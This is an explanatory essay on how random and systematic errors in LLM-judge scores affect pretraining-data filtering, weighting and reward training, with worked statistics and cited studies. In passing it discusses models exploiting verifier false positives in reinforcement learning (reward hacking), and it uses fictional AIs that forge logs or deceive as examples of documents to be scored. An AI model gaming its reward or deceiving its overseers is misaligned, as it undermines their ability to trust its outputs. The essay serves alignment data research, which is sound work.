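# Random and systematic error in LLM document scores, and which matters more in training

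## How language models score documents for training

Large language models (LLMs) acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word or word fragment across hundreds of millions of documents, most of them web pages. Developers drop some of the documents they collect and repeat others. Since about 2024, they have often based these choices on scores from a second language model, which rates documents for a quality such as educational value or safety.

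These scores contain both random errors, which follow no pattern, and systematic errors, which recur with some feature of the text, as when a model rates long documents too highly. One claim, relevant to any project that trains on scored text, is that random errors largely average out over millions of documents, whereas the trained model learns the systematic errors and amplifies them.

### From written criteria to a scored corpus

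The standard pipeline comes from FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset of educational English web pages. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant approach to model-based filtering since then. A developer writes scoring criteria, usually a scale with a description of each level, and prompts a capable LLM, the judge, to score a sample of documents against them. The developer then trains a much smaller model on the judge's scores and runs this distilled classifier over the whole corpus. A document score is the number either model gives a document, and the target quality is the property the score should measure.

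Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of flagging text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, did best on their test set, but it cost too much to run over an entire pretraining corpus, so they used a far smaller model that did almost as well. The smaller model scored 0.94 on F1, against 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1. By contrast, Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposed having an LLM assess every document, and estimated that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3.

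The scoring pipeline for LilMoo, a small Hindi language model, is a simple example. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) wrote one prompt for educational usefulness and another for toxicity, each with a five-level scale. The open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, acting as judge, scored a random sample of 320,000 documents on both. The researchers then trained classifiers on those scores by fitting a small layer on top of an existing Hindi text encoder, which they kept fixed, and used the classifiers to score a corpus of about 83.6 million documents. The judge scored only about one document in 260, and the other scores are the classifiers' estimates of what the judge would have given.

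*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, called JQL, that starts with human scores. Fifteen annotators scored 511 English web documents for educational value from 0 to 5, with three annotators per document. Despite written guidelines, some annotators in a pilot partly misunderstood the task until the team trained them. The resulting scores served as reference labels, a small set of scores from a more trusted source, used to check a judge. The team translated the 511 documents into 35 languages, tested a range of LLMs on them, and chose strong performers from three model families (Gemma, Mistral and Llama). Each of these judges then scored every document three times in a new sample of about 14 million, with up to 500,000 per language, giving each document nine scores.

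Ali and colleagues used this material to train a separate small classifier for each judge, on 500,000 documents spread evenly over the languages. All the classifiers share one embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, so adding another takes very little extra computation. A single graphics processor handles about 11,000 documents a minute. A document entered the training set only if all three classifiers scored it above a chosen percentile. The stricter of two cut-offs kept 15.8% fewer tokens (words or word fragments) than an existing rule-based filter, and models trained on the resulting set did about 7% better on benchmark questions, averaged over 13 languages.

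Idahl and colleagues object to rating a document with a single score. A legal analysis may contain much careful reasoning but rate poorly as teaching material, so a filter for educational value would discard it. Their propella-1 models instead annotate 18 properties at once, following a rubric of about 8,000 words. The largest has only 4 billion parameters, and on 3,936 graphics processors it annotated around 500 million documents in three and a half hours. The team checked its output on 3,000 documents against that of Google's Gemini-3-Pro. LLMs had also annotated the training data, so this test would count any quirk they share with Gemini as accuracy.

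Distilled classifiers are also reused in other projects. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, used it in filtering 600 billion tokens, and released it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the same classifier over a corpus of about 500 million documents for a different purpose. Any errors it had learned from the 10,000 labels carried over to the new corpus.

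### What developers do with a score

The simplest use of these scores is filtering, which means keeping the documents on one side of a threshold and dropping the rest. Fatimah and colleagues removed every document with a toxicity score of 4 or more, which came to 498,892 documents, or 0.6% of the corpus. A stricter filter for dangerous chemistry catches more of it, but will at some point start to remove ordinary chemistry too.

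Score weighting keeps every document but gives high-scoring ones more influence, either by weighting them more heavily in the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) or by sampling them more often. Developers often combine it with filtering. For the bilingual version of LilMoo, the team first dropped Hindi documents with an educational score below 3, then repeated the higher-scoring ones more often as training went on. Dolma 3, the corpus that Minder and colleagues drew on, repeats documents two to seven times as part of its quality weighting.

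A developer can also leave the mixture unchanged and insert control tokens, which are markers that label a text as good or bad. The model learns what kind of writing goes with each marker, and the developer can later steer it towards the good kind. Maini and colleagues inserted a harmfulness tag into flagged passages during training. When the finished model writes, their search procedure favours continuations that the tag is unlikely to follow. Chen and colleagues point out that the model still learns the harmful material and that a determined user may extract it.

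In reinforcement learning, the model produces a text, a scorer grades it, and training uses the score as a reward, making highly graded texts more likely. Because the model being trained writes the documents, the kind of documents being scored changes in response to the scores. The scorer is often a preference model, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, also tried such a model as a filter, to select example conversations in which an AI declines a tempting but unethical action. The preference model worked less well than a prompted judge, which had brought only a modest improvement. They suspect that the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in that setting.

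### Alignment criteria

Some developers now want scores for alignment, a less familiar quality than educational value or toxicity. Alignment is how far an AI system's conduct matches the goals and values its designers intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) found that the way pretraining text depicts AI systems affects how the trained model behaves, which gives developers a reason to apply such criteria to ordinary documents.

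An early example was Clarke's proposal that an LLM give each document a score from 0 to 100 for the probability that it exhibits deception, power-seeking or anything else the developer wants to avoid. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) prompts an LLM to give web documents two independent scores, one for how good they would be as an assistant's answer and one for harmful, coercive or otherwise misaligned content. Criteria can be very fine-grained. The standard judge in Petri, a tool for auditing how models behave in conversation, scores 40 dimensions in one pass, using a prompt of roughly 10,000 words. One dimension is how "concerning" the model's behaviour is, out of 10. Its guidelines, reproduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), assign a 2 or 3 to a weak, unstated bias in favour of wider use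 of AI.

Nobody can check whether an honesty score of 2 is correct in the way a program can check a sum. The score depends first on what honesty is, and philosophers and developers define it differently. Evans and colleagues (2021) call an AI truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. An AI character that sincerely repeats a false rumour is then honest without being truthful. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) rejects this notion of honesty as too simple and defends a more demanding one. Anthropic sets another standard in the constitution for its Claude models. The passage on honesty, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes, rules out even white lies. Under that standard, a story in which a robot nurse comforts a dying man with a kind falsehood should score low, though many thoughtful readers would score it high.

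Developers work around the lack of correct labels in various ways, none of them fully satisfactory. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had LLMs write harmful and harmless ones. The prompted judge scored highest on this synthetic test, but when they added it as a second step to the filter for real pretraining data, the filter no longer reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous material. They think the real documents may have differed too much from the synthetic ones.

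Minder and colleagues used a judge to grade short comments that a model had written on pretraining documents in light of a constitution. They compared its grades with 120 reviews by six of the co-authors, who were still revising the guidelines as they reviewed. Over about 50 revisions of the judge's prompt, its agreement with the reviewers rose from 0.37 to a moderate 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

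### A running example and some statistics

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents about AI systems and wants to score each one from 0 to 10 for how well it depicts AI systems acting honestly. A short story in which a ship's computer admits a navigation error should score near 10. A thriller whose AI forges its logs should score near 0, though the right score is less clear if the plot centers on exposing the forgery. An LLM judge scores a sample of 100,000 documents, and a distilled classifier scores all 10 million.

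The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by their number. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, and is the average of their squared distances from it. If one judge scores the ship's computer story five times and gives 5, 6, 7, 6 and 6, the mean is 6 and the variance is 0.4. If another judge gives 2, 10, 6, 4 and 8, the mean is again 6 but the variance is 8, and a single score from this judge could have been as low as 2 or as high as 10. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and expresses the spread in points on the scale. It is about 0.6 for the first judge and 2.8 for the second.

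Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from 1, when they rise in exact proportion, through 0, when there is no such tendency, to −1, when one falls as the other rises. A common variant, Spearman correlation, compares only rankings. Ali and colleagues used it to choose their judges because judges can rank documents similarly while giving them different scores. In their results, the classifier trained on Gemma's scores gave the highest scores on average, followed by those trained on Mistral's and Llama's, but the Spearman correlations between the classifiers exceeded 0.87. A rule such as "keep everything from 3 upwards" would have kept very different amounts of text depending on the judge, so the team set its thresholds by percentile.

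Correlation can also reveal systematic errors. If the developer knew how far each honesty score was from its correct value, and those errors correlated with document length, then length would be affecting the score independently of honesty.

The claim that systematic error matters more than random error in training affects how a developer should spend a budget. The developer could pay for three scores per document from the same judge and average them, which would reduce the variance. But if the judge overrates polished prose, the average will overrate it just as much. The developer could instead pay people to read a few hundred documents and look for that kind of preference. Anyone who builds a pretraining corpus or designs rewards faces this choice. It also matters to teams such as Kutasov and colleagues, who train models on LLM-written stories about AIs behaving admirably and need to know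 which stories are good. Ali and colleagues required three classifiers to agree, both to reduce the influence of any one annotator's biases and to reduce noise. If the claim holds, most of the benefit comes from reducing the influence of the biases.

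## What makes a scoring error random or systematic

A kitchen scale can show the difference between random and systematic error. If someone weighs the same bag of flour ten times, the readings may scatter by a gram or two in either direction, and their average will be closer to the truth than most of the single readings. If the scale already reads 20 grams when empty, that adds 20 grams to every reading and to the average. The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the standard glossary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. It adds that random error is generally assumed to be zero on average.

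An LLM judge can make both random and systematic errors on one document. The steadier of the two judges in the earlier example gave the ship's computer story scores between 5 and 7. Averaging those scores removes the variation, but the average is still about 4 points lower than the story deserves.

However, developers scoring a corpus of 10 million documents usually score each one only once, so they need to know whether the errors on different documents have anything in common.

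### A definition for scored documents

For that purpose it helps to split each score into four parts:

*score = target quality + constant offset + side-feature error + remainder*

The constant offset is an error of the same size on every document, as when a strict judge scores everything one point too low. A side feature is any property other than the target quality that affects the score, such as length, polish, dialect or genre. The side-feature error is the combined effect of these properties, centered to average zero over the corpus. The remainder is the part of the error that no feature predicts.

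Suppose the judge takes a point off every document, adds 1.5 for polished prose and subtracts 1.5 for plain prose. A polished story that deserves an 8 for honesty might get 8 − 1 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 8.2. A plainly written forum post about an equally honest AI might get 8 − 1 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 5.9. The last adjustments, −0.3 and +0.4, are random error. The effect of polish is systematic error because it recurs whenever the prose is polished or plain. The one-point deduction is also systematic by the textbook definition, but it is worth separating because it sometimes doesn't affect which documents a developer keeps.

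*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses a similar split in a mathematical model of hiring, peer review and other selection procedures. In the model, each evaluator sees the sum of a candidate's true quality, a bias tied to the candidate's visible features, and noise drawn afresh for each judgment.

The definition has to hold the target quality fixed, because some features correlate with that quality for good reasons. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated LLM and human scores for 120 written requests from learners of English to a professor. Longer requests tended to be more appropriate, since softening a request takes extra words. Length had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the LLM scores. The error is the extra credit that a long request gets over an equally appropriate short one, so a correlation between length and score does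 not prove error.

Research on reinforcement learning uses nearly the same distinction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied training in which an automatic verifier rewards each answer with 1 if it seems right and 0 if it seems wrong. They call an error random if, among answers that deserve the same verdict, it is independent of both the question and the answer. For example, a verifier that flips one in five verdicts at random makes random errors. A systematic error is determined by the question and the answer, as when the verifier accepts anything that contains a certain keyword. The rates of random error stay constant throughout training, but the rates of systematic error can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid it.

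Fixing the true verdict matters most on a short scale. A right answer can only lose its reward and a wrong one can only gain it, so even errors made by lot go along with correctness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies that adopts the same definition, give the arithmetic for errors that depend only on the true verdict:

*average reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward*

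Here *f* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards, and *m* is the share of right answers that it rejects. If *f* is 20% and *m* is 10%, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.9. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still score higher. Random error also narrows the gap between scores near the ends of a 0-to-10 scale, since a thriller that deserves a 0 can only score too high. This pulls scores towards the middle without favouring any style or genre.

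An error is fully random only if no feature of the document predicts either its direction or its size. This independence is a stricter condition than having errors that average zero for every kind of document. Suppose a judge is less consistent on long documents than on short ones but errs upwards as often as downwards on both. Length then predicts the size of the error, though not its direction. If the documents all deserve a 5 and the errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 points for long documents and 1 point for short ones, about 16% of the long documents would score 8 or more, against roughly 0.1% of the short ones. A filter with its threshold at 8 would therefore favour long documents. Arbuzov lists among the known results on selection that a fixed threshold admits too many from the group with the noisier scores.

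### Two senses of "unbiased"

A developer who calls a judge unbiased may mean that its errors average zero over the whole corpus, or that they average zero for every kind of document. A judge can meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. Suppose half the documents are polished and half are plain, and the judge overrates the polished ones by 1.5 points and underrates the plain ones by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but with a threshold of 8 it accepts a polished document that deserves a 7 and rejects a plain one that deserves a 9.

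Kishore built a case like this into the simulation by setting the LLM scores so that their average almost exactly matched the human average. The combined LLM score also passed the usual tests of agreement and agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another. Yet the LLM scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation of length).

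*Noise*, a 2021 book on human judgment by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "bias" to mean average error. It compares judgments to shots at a target, where bias is a cluster away from the bullseye and noise is scatter. If each document were one mark on the target, the errors of the judge that likes polish would look like scatter centred on the bullseye. A reader would see two clusters on opposite sides of the bullseye only after colouring the marks by writing style.

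An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the clusters either. Sibony and Sunstein point out that bias and noise contribute to total error in the same way. So does an error that depends on polish. If that error is plus or minus 1.5 points, it adds 2.25 to the average squared error, as much as random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer comparing two judges by accuracy alone could not tell which one's errors depend on polish.

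### One judge or many

*Noise* also separates errors by source, using the example of two courtroom judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be tougher on average, which is level noise. Either may decide differently when tired than when rested, which is occasion noise. The two may also rank the cases differently, because one is moved by a vulnerable victim and the other by a repeat offence. Sibony and Sunstein call this pattern noise and say it is the largest of the three in many settings. The part of pattern noise that persists from day to day is a judge's stable idiosyncratic error.

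A judge's overall severity, bias toward certain kinds of case, and variation from one occasion to the next all count as noise in a courthouse, where defendants are assigned judges by chance. In one study that the book describes, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half. When a single LLM scores a whole corpus, every document gets the same judge. The LLM's severity becomes a constant offset, and its bias toward a certain kind of story raises the score of every story of that kind, so both errors are systematic. Only the variation between runs can still differ between documents without a pattern. Measurement guidelines from the US standards institute NIST note that a random component of uncertainty may become systematic, or the reverse, when someone uses the measured quantity for a different purpose.

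Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured all three components by having 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. The essays and their topics accounted for about 60% of the variance in the scores. Differences in the judges' average severity (level) accounted for 16.7%, disagreements between judges about particular essays (the idiosyncratic part) for 14.3%, and differences between runs of the same judge for 7.8%. Level was therefore the largest source of error in this panel, but it doesn't change how a judge ranks the essays. About two-thirds of the error that does change rankings would recur each time the same judge scored the same essays.

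The choice between one judge and many also changes what a reliability statistic counts as error. Kishore uses generalizability theory, a method for dividing the variance of scores among its sources. If the developer treats a fixed panel of three models as representative of all competent LLM judges, the models' disagreements about particular requests count as error, and the reliability of their combined score is 0.93 out of 1. If the developer only cares about these three models' scores, the disagreements no longer count as error and reliability rises to 0.98, though the scores are no more accurate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that with one judge and one prompt, nobody can separate the judge's errors from real differences between the documents or the criteria using the scores alone.

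Arbuzov avoids the ambiguity by calling all of an evaluator's persistent errors bias, including the stable tendencies that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise. That usage better fits a corpus scored by a single judge.

Adding judges can make idiosyncratic error more like random error if the judges' idiosyncrasies differ, but those of LLMs often overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 errors that one judge model had made on HealthBench, a set of medical test cases, with the verdicts of three LLM judges. The three gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% that independent errors would produce. Gupta and Joshi report a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much independent information as two. An error that nearly all LLMs make remains systematic however many of them score the corpus.

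### A judge that repeats its mistakes exactly

Temperature controls how much chance enters when a model picks each word. At zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, so a judge should give a document the same score every time. By the textbook definition, all its errors are then systematic, because repeating the scoring no longer reduces them. But lowering the temperature does not give the errors on different documents anything in common. It is as if the judge had rolled a die once for each document and recorded the result, so the errors stay the same when it rescores a document but still follow no pattern across the corpus.

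An error is systematic only if it can be predicted from features that many documents share. A document's exact wording also predicts a repeatable error, but if that counted as a feature, every repeatable error would be systematic and the distinction would be useless for training.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero removes much of the variation between runs but little other error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly compare pairs of answers to 29 questions. At the default temperature, 13% to 14% of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict. At zero, the judges were more consistent, but some verdicts still changed between runs, possibly because of rounding and other details of how the provider's computers run the models. Sunkavalli found that temperature hardly affected a judge's average severity, which moved by no more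 than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale for any of the 11 judges tested at both settings.

Some of the remaining error may depend on incidental wording. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), judges with no randomness in their word choice changed their verdicts after small edits to the text. Adding informal filler words changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts, while each type of simple edit changed about 2% of a GPT model's. If such edits raise scores as often as they lower them, their effects will look random across millions of documents. But if fillers mostly lower scores, the judge has a systematic error against informal writing. The share of changed verdicts is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which kind of error this is.

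### A uniformly strict judge

Suppose a judge scores every document 2 points too low. A developer who keeps the top 10% of 10 million documents still gets the same million as with correct scores, but one who keeps everything that scores 7 or more gets only documents that deserve at least a 9. As Arbuzov describes it, a shift of the whole pool doesn't affect ranking but changes how many documents pass a threshold fixed in advance. Kishore likewise separates relative error, which changes the order of the scores, from absolute error, which also includes shifts of the whole set.

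A judge's severity can cause many wrong decisions when the pass mark is fixed. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Brazilian essays. The strictest of the cheap judges, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against the human scores. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average severity from 100 human-scored essays and corrected its scores by that amount. The wrongly failed share fell to 10%, but the wrongly passed share rose from 1% to 16%. Errors remained because the judge's disagreement with the human scores also varied from essay to essay, which a single correction could not fix.

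A judge's severity can also vary within a corpus. Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the judges on four sets of English essays. On two sets, every judge was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human raters. On a third the effect was absent, and on a set of long narratives it reversed. Differences between kinds of text matter more for training. If a judge scores fiction 2 points too low and everything else accurately, its error is a constant offset as long as the corpus contains only fiction. Once the developer adds news articles and forum posts, the same strictness becomes a side-feature error, and even a top-10% rule will keep too little fiction.

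### An error that copies share

Web corpora contain many near-copies. For example, a company might publish a press release praising its chatbot's candour, and 5,000 websites might reprint it with small changes. Suppose the distilled classifier overrates the press release by 3 points, for no reason that applies to any other text. If the corpus contained only one copy, this error would be random. With the reprints, up to 5,000 documents have nearly the same error in the same direction, and a model trained on them sees the same wording and message each time. The error is then systematic, because it is tied to content that many documents share. A judge that is sensitive to small edits might score the copies differently, and some of the error would then cancel.

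Scoring errors can also occur together in reinforcement learning, because the model answers each question several times in a row. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.53, though some questions may simply be harder to check. Such errors are neither purely random nor purely systematic. In a set of 10 million documents, a shared cause of error matters in practice if it affects a million of them, but not if it affects only two.

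### Private readings and misnamed scores

Written criteria leave room for interpretation. If the honesty criteria include "the AI does not conceal relevant information", one judge might mark down a hospital assistant that declines to reveal a patient's diagnosis to a visitor, while another might see nothing wrong. Across many judges, this difference is pattern noise. But if the first judge scores the whole corpus, it marks down every story about an AI that keeps a confidence, and the error is systematic.

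Errors do cluster in this way. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of claims each answer should contain. Five of the 130 claims (4%) accounted for 25 of its 85 errors (29%). Nearly all the errors were in the same direction. The judge marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present, but only 0.1% of the present claims as missing. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that 19 judges differed by more than chance would explain in the weight they gave to 85 of 87 text attributes. All of them gave credit for correctness, but Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy, and Gemma-4-31B put more on following instructions.

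In the extreme case, a score may be perfectly consistent but measure something other than what its name suggests. An "honesty" score, for example, might track how polite the AI in the story sounds. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. Disagreement among the humans can hardly explain this, since the average correlation between any two raters was 0.967. Scores this consistent contain little error that varies from run to run, but the study does not establish what they measured instead.

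Whether the politeness score is in error depends on what it is meant to measure. If the developer renamed the target "politeness", the same scores could be accurate. Gupta and Joshi make this point about mathematics, where a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. Honesty leaves far more room for such choices. A judge that gives high scores to the robot nurse's kind falsehood makes a systematic error under the standard Anthropic sets for Claude, but not under one that permits white lies. A developer who hasn't chosen between these standards can't yet say how large the judge's systematic error is.

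### What the trained model can learn

For training, an error is systematic if it correlates with something the model can learn. A judge's bias towards polish is systematic because polished documents share recognisable wording and structure. If the error were instead set by rolling a die once for each document, it would be random in this sense, even though it would be the same every time the document was scored.

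The model must also be able to detect the feature, directly or indirectly. Suppose a judge sees the date each page was crawled and overrates recent pages, but the developer removes the dates before training. If recent pages differed from older ones only in date, the model couldn't connect the higher scores to anything, and the error would act like random error. But recent pages also cover different events and contain more AI-written text, and the model could learn those differences without seeing a date.

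In reinforcement learning, the model must also be able to produce the feature in its own answers often enough for rewards to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can do this. They conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues support the same conclusion. In filtering, the model cannot produce documents to suit the judge, so a systematic error can only change which existing documents the model learns from and how often it sees them.

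## The argument that random error averages out and systematic error does not

The case for worrying more about systematic error rests on four premises:

1. A random error carries no information about any feature of the document.
2. Errors on different documents are independent of each other.
3. Training responds to averages over many documents.
4. If those averages tilt consistently towards some feature, the model learns the tilt.

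If the first three hold, random errors have almost no effect on side features. In a corpus with equal numbers of polished and plain documents, random errors that raise scores let through about as many polished documents as plain ones, and any difference is tiny compared with a million kept documents. If the last two hold, a model trained on the choices of a judge that consistently overrates polish will learn from unusually polished text.

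### What each premise needs

Random errors carry no information by definition, so that premise fails only when a developer mistakes another kind of error for random error. This is easy to do with a judge whose only fault is that it scores long documents less consistently than short ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a mathematical study of optimising an imperfect measure, constructs a subtler case. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true quality, and only the frequency of very large errors differs between levels. Even so, selecting for ever higher scores drives the average true quality down without limit.

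Errors in different documents are not independent when they have a common cause. For example, if the provider updates the judge halfway through scoring a corpus sorted by website, the errors will differ between websites, although nothing in the texts caused them. Near-copies are a more common problem. With a million kept documents and independent errors, chance typically moves the average polish by about 0.001 standard deviations, which is one divided by the square root of a million. If those documents are 200 texts with 5,000 copies each, and the copies share their errors, the filter has in effect made only 200 decisions, and chance typically moves the average by about 0.07 standard deviations.

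Training responds to averages because each update changes the model slightly, in the direction that would make a whole batch of documents easier to predict, so one misjudged document usually has little effect. It matters more if the developer repeats it, since the model may memorise it, or if the dataset is small. In a set of 100 stories for further training, chance would typically move the average polish by 0.1 standard deviations, and among several hundred side features one or two would probably move by 0.3. Rare content has the same problem even in a huge corpus, because errors on a topic with 40 documents can average out only across those 40.

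The last premise holds only if the model can detect the tilt and later training does not undo it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model learns from a tilt alone in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, then kept the 30 billion that scored highest on the FineWeb-Edu classifier for educational value. Science and technology rose from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, and encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. They then built another training set with the same mixture of topics and formats, but picked the documents within each category at random. A model trained on this set achieved 84% of the filter's average gain across nine benchmarks.

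The filter's developers presumably wanted some of that shift, since science pages are often educational. But a model learns from an unwanted shift in the same way. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model trained on the filtered text scored 56.0%, slightly below the 57.5% of a model trained on unfiltered text. The mixture doesn't explain all of a filter's effect. Using topics and formats alone, Wettig and colleagues could reproduce only 35% of the gain from a different quality classifier, so most of its benefit came from which documents it chose within each category.

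A consistent bias in a small part of the data can change what a model learns. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined reward models, the preference models that score answers in reinforcement learning. One favoured answers containing lists 51% of the time. The figure rose to 77.5% when examples that favoured lists made up 0.7% of the training mixture. Mislabelling the same number of examples at random would have counted against lists about as often as for them. A bias can have an effect even when a reader can't see it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a model trained on preference data selected for faint statistical traces of a trait showed more of that trait than one trained on a random subset.

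### The selection shift of a feature

The selection shift of a feature is its average among the kept documents minus its average in the whole corpus. A short derivation shows what determines it. Let *g* be the amount of the feature in a document, and let *K* be 1 if the filter keeps the document and 0 if it doesn't. Dropped documents contribute nothing to *K × g*, so the average of *g* among the kept documents is the corpus average of *K × g* divided by the corpus average of *K*. Subtracting the corpus average of *g* gives:

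*selection shift = (average of K × g − average of K × average of g) ÷ average of K*

The part in brackets is the covariance of *K* and *g*, which is positive if the filter tends to keep documents with more of the feature. The average of *K* is the share of documents kept. Therefore:

*selection shift = covariance of K and g ÷ share kept*

For example, suppose a corpus has five polished documents (*g* = 1) and five plain ones (*g* = 0), and a filter keeps three polished ones and one plain one. The average of *K × g* is 0.3, and the product of the two averages is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the covariance is 0.1. Dividing by the share kept, 0.4, gives a shift of 0.25. Counting directly gives the same shift, from 50% polished in the corpus to 75% in the kept set.

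The result is pure algebra and holds for any filter and any feature. Evolutionary biologists call it the Price equation, after Price (1970), *Selection and Covariance*, and use it to describe how the average of a trait changes when some individuals leave more offspring than others.

Random error enters through the probability that a document passes the filter. A story that deserves a 7 might have a 30% chance of scoring above the threshold. Which of the many such stories get lucky has nothing to do with their features, so in a large corpus the shift comes very close to the following:

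*expected selection shift = covariance of g and the probability of being kept ÷ share kept*

If a feature is unrelated both to the target quality and to the judge's errors, this covariance is zero.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applied the same identity to surveys, where the "kept" people are those who respond, and split it into three factors:

*selection shift = correlation of K and g × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of g*

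Here *f* is the share kept. If a filter keeps 10%, the square root is 3, so the shift in standard deviations is three times the correlation. When a filter ignores the feature, chance still produces a correlation, typically one divided by the square root of the corpus size. For 10 million documents that is about 0.0003, so the shift is again about 0.001 standard deviations.

A fairly weak correlation between a topic and passing a filter can greatly change the topic's share of the text. In the test by Wettig and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu classifier kept 15% of the text. Their figures imply that it kept about 58% of the science and technology text and 13% of everything else. The correlation between being about science and passing the filter was therefore only about 0.25, but the share of science nearly quadrupled.

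### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges score the 10 million documents about AI systems. Let *q* be how honestly a document depicts its AI, and *g* how polished its prose is. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent, so polished documents are on average no more honest than plain ones. Judge A's score is *q* plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Judge B's score is *q* + *g*, with no random noise. The developer keeps the top 10%.

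| | Perfect judge | Judge A (random error) | Judge B (polish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with quality | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shift in quality | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Shift in polish | 0 | 0, give or take 0.001 | 1.24 |
| Shift in quality after averaging nine scores with independent noise | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.24 |

The shifts are in standard deviations. On a bell curve, the top 10% lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which is the figure for the perfect judge. The scores from A and B have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41 and the average kept score is 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for scores made up of true value plus independent noise. When both follow bell curves, the increase in score from selection divides between them in proportion to their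 variances. The variances here are equal, so quality accounts for half of the 2.48, or 1.24.

The other 1.24 comes from noise under judge A and from polish under judge B. Judge A's filter favors documents that scored high partly by chance, but the noise is not in the text, so a model trained on those documents cannot learn it. Polish is in the text, so a model can learn it. Of the documents kept under B, 95% have above-average polish, compared with half of those kept under A and half of the corpus.

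Judge B also creates a relationship between honesty and polish that the corpus did not contain. A plain document passes only if its AI is very honest, whereas a highly polished one can pass with a less honest AI. Quality and polish therefore have a correlation of −0.71 among the documents B keeps. A model trained on this set could learn that AIs in polished prose are less honest than AIs in plain prose. Judge A's filter creates a similar trade-off between quality and luck, but luck, again, is not visible in the text.

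Averaging nine scores per document reduces the variance of A's noise from 1 to 1/9, so A filters almost as well as a perfect judge. Averaging doesn't help B, which gives each document the same score all nine times. Many real judges make both kinds of error, and averaging their scores also strengthens selection for the systematic error. If a judge's score is the sum of quality, polish and noise, each with variance 1, filtering on one score per document raises average quality and polish by 1.01 each. Filtering on the average of nine scores raises both by 1.21, because noise weakens selection for polish as well as for quality, and averaging reduces the noise.

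The improvement for A also requires the nine scores to have independent errors. Nine runs of one judge share any error the judge makes consistently, and different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

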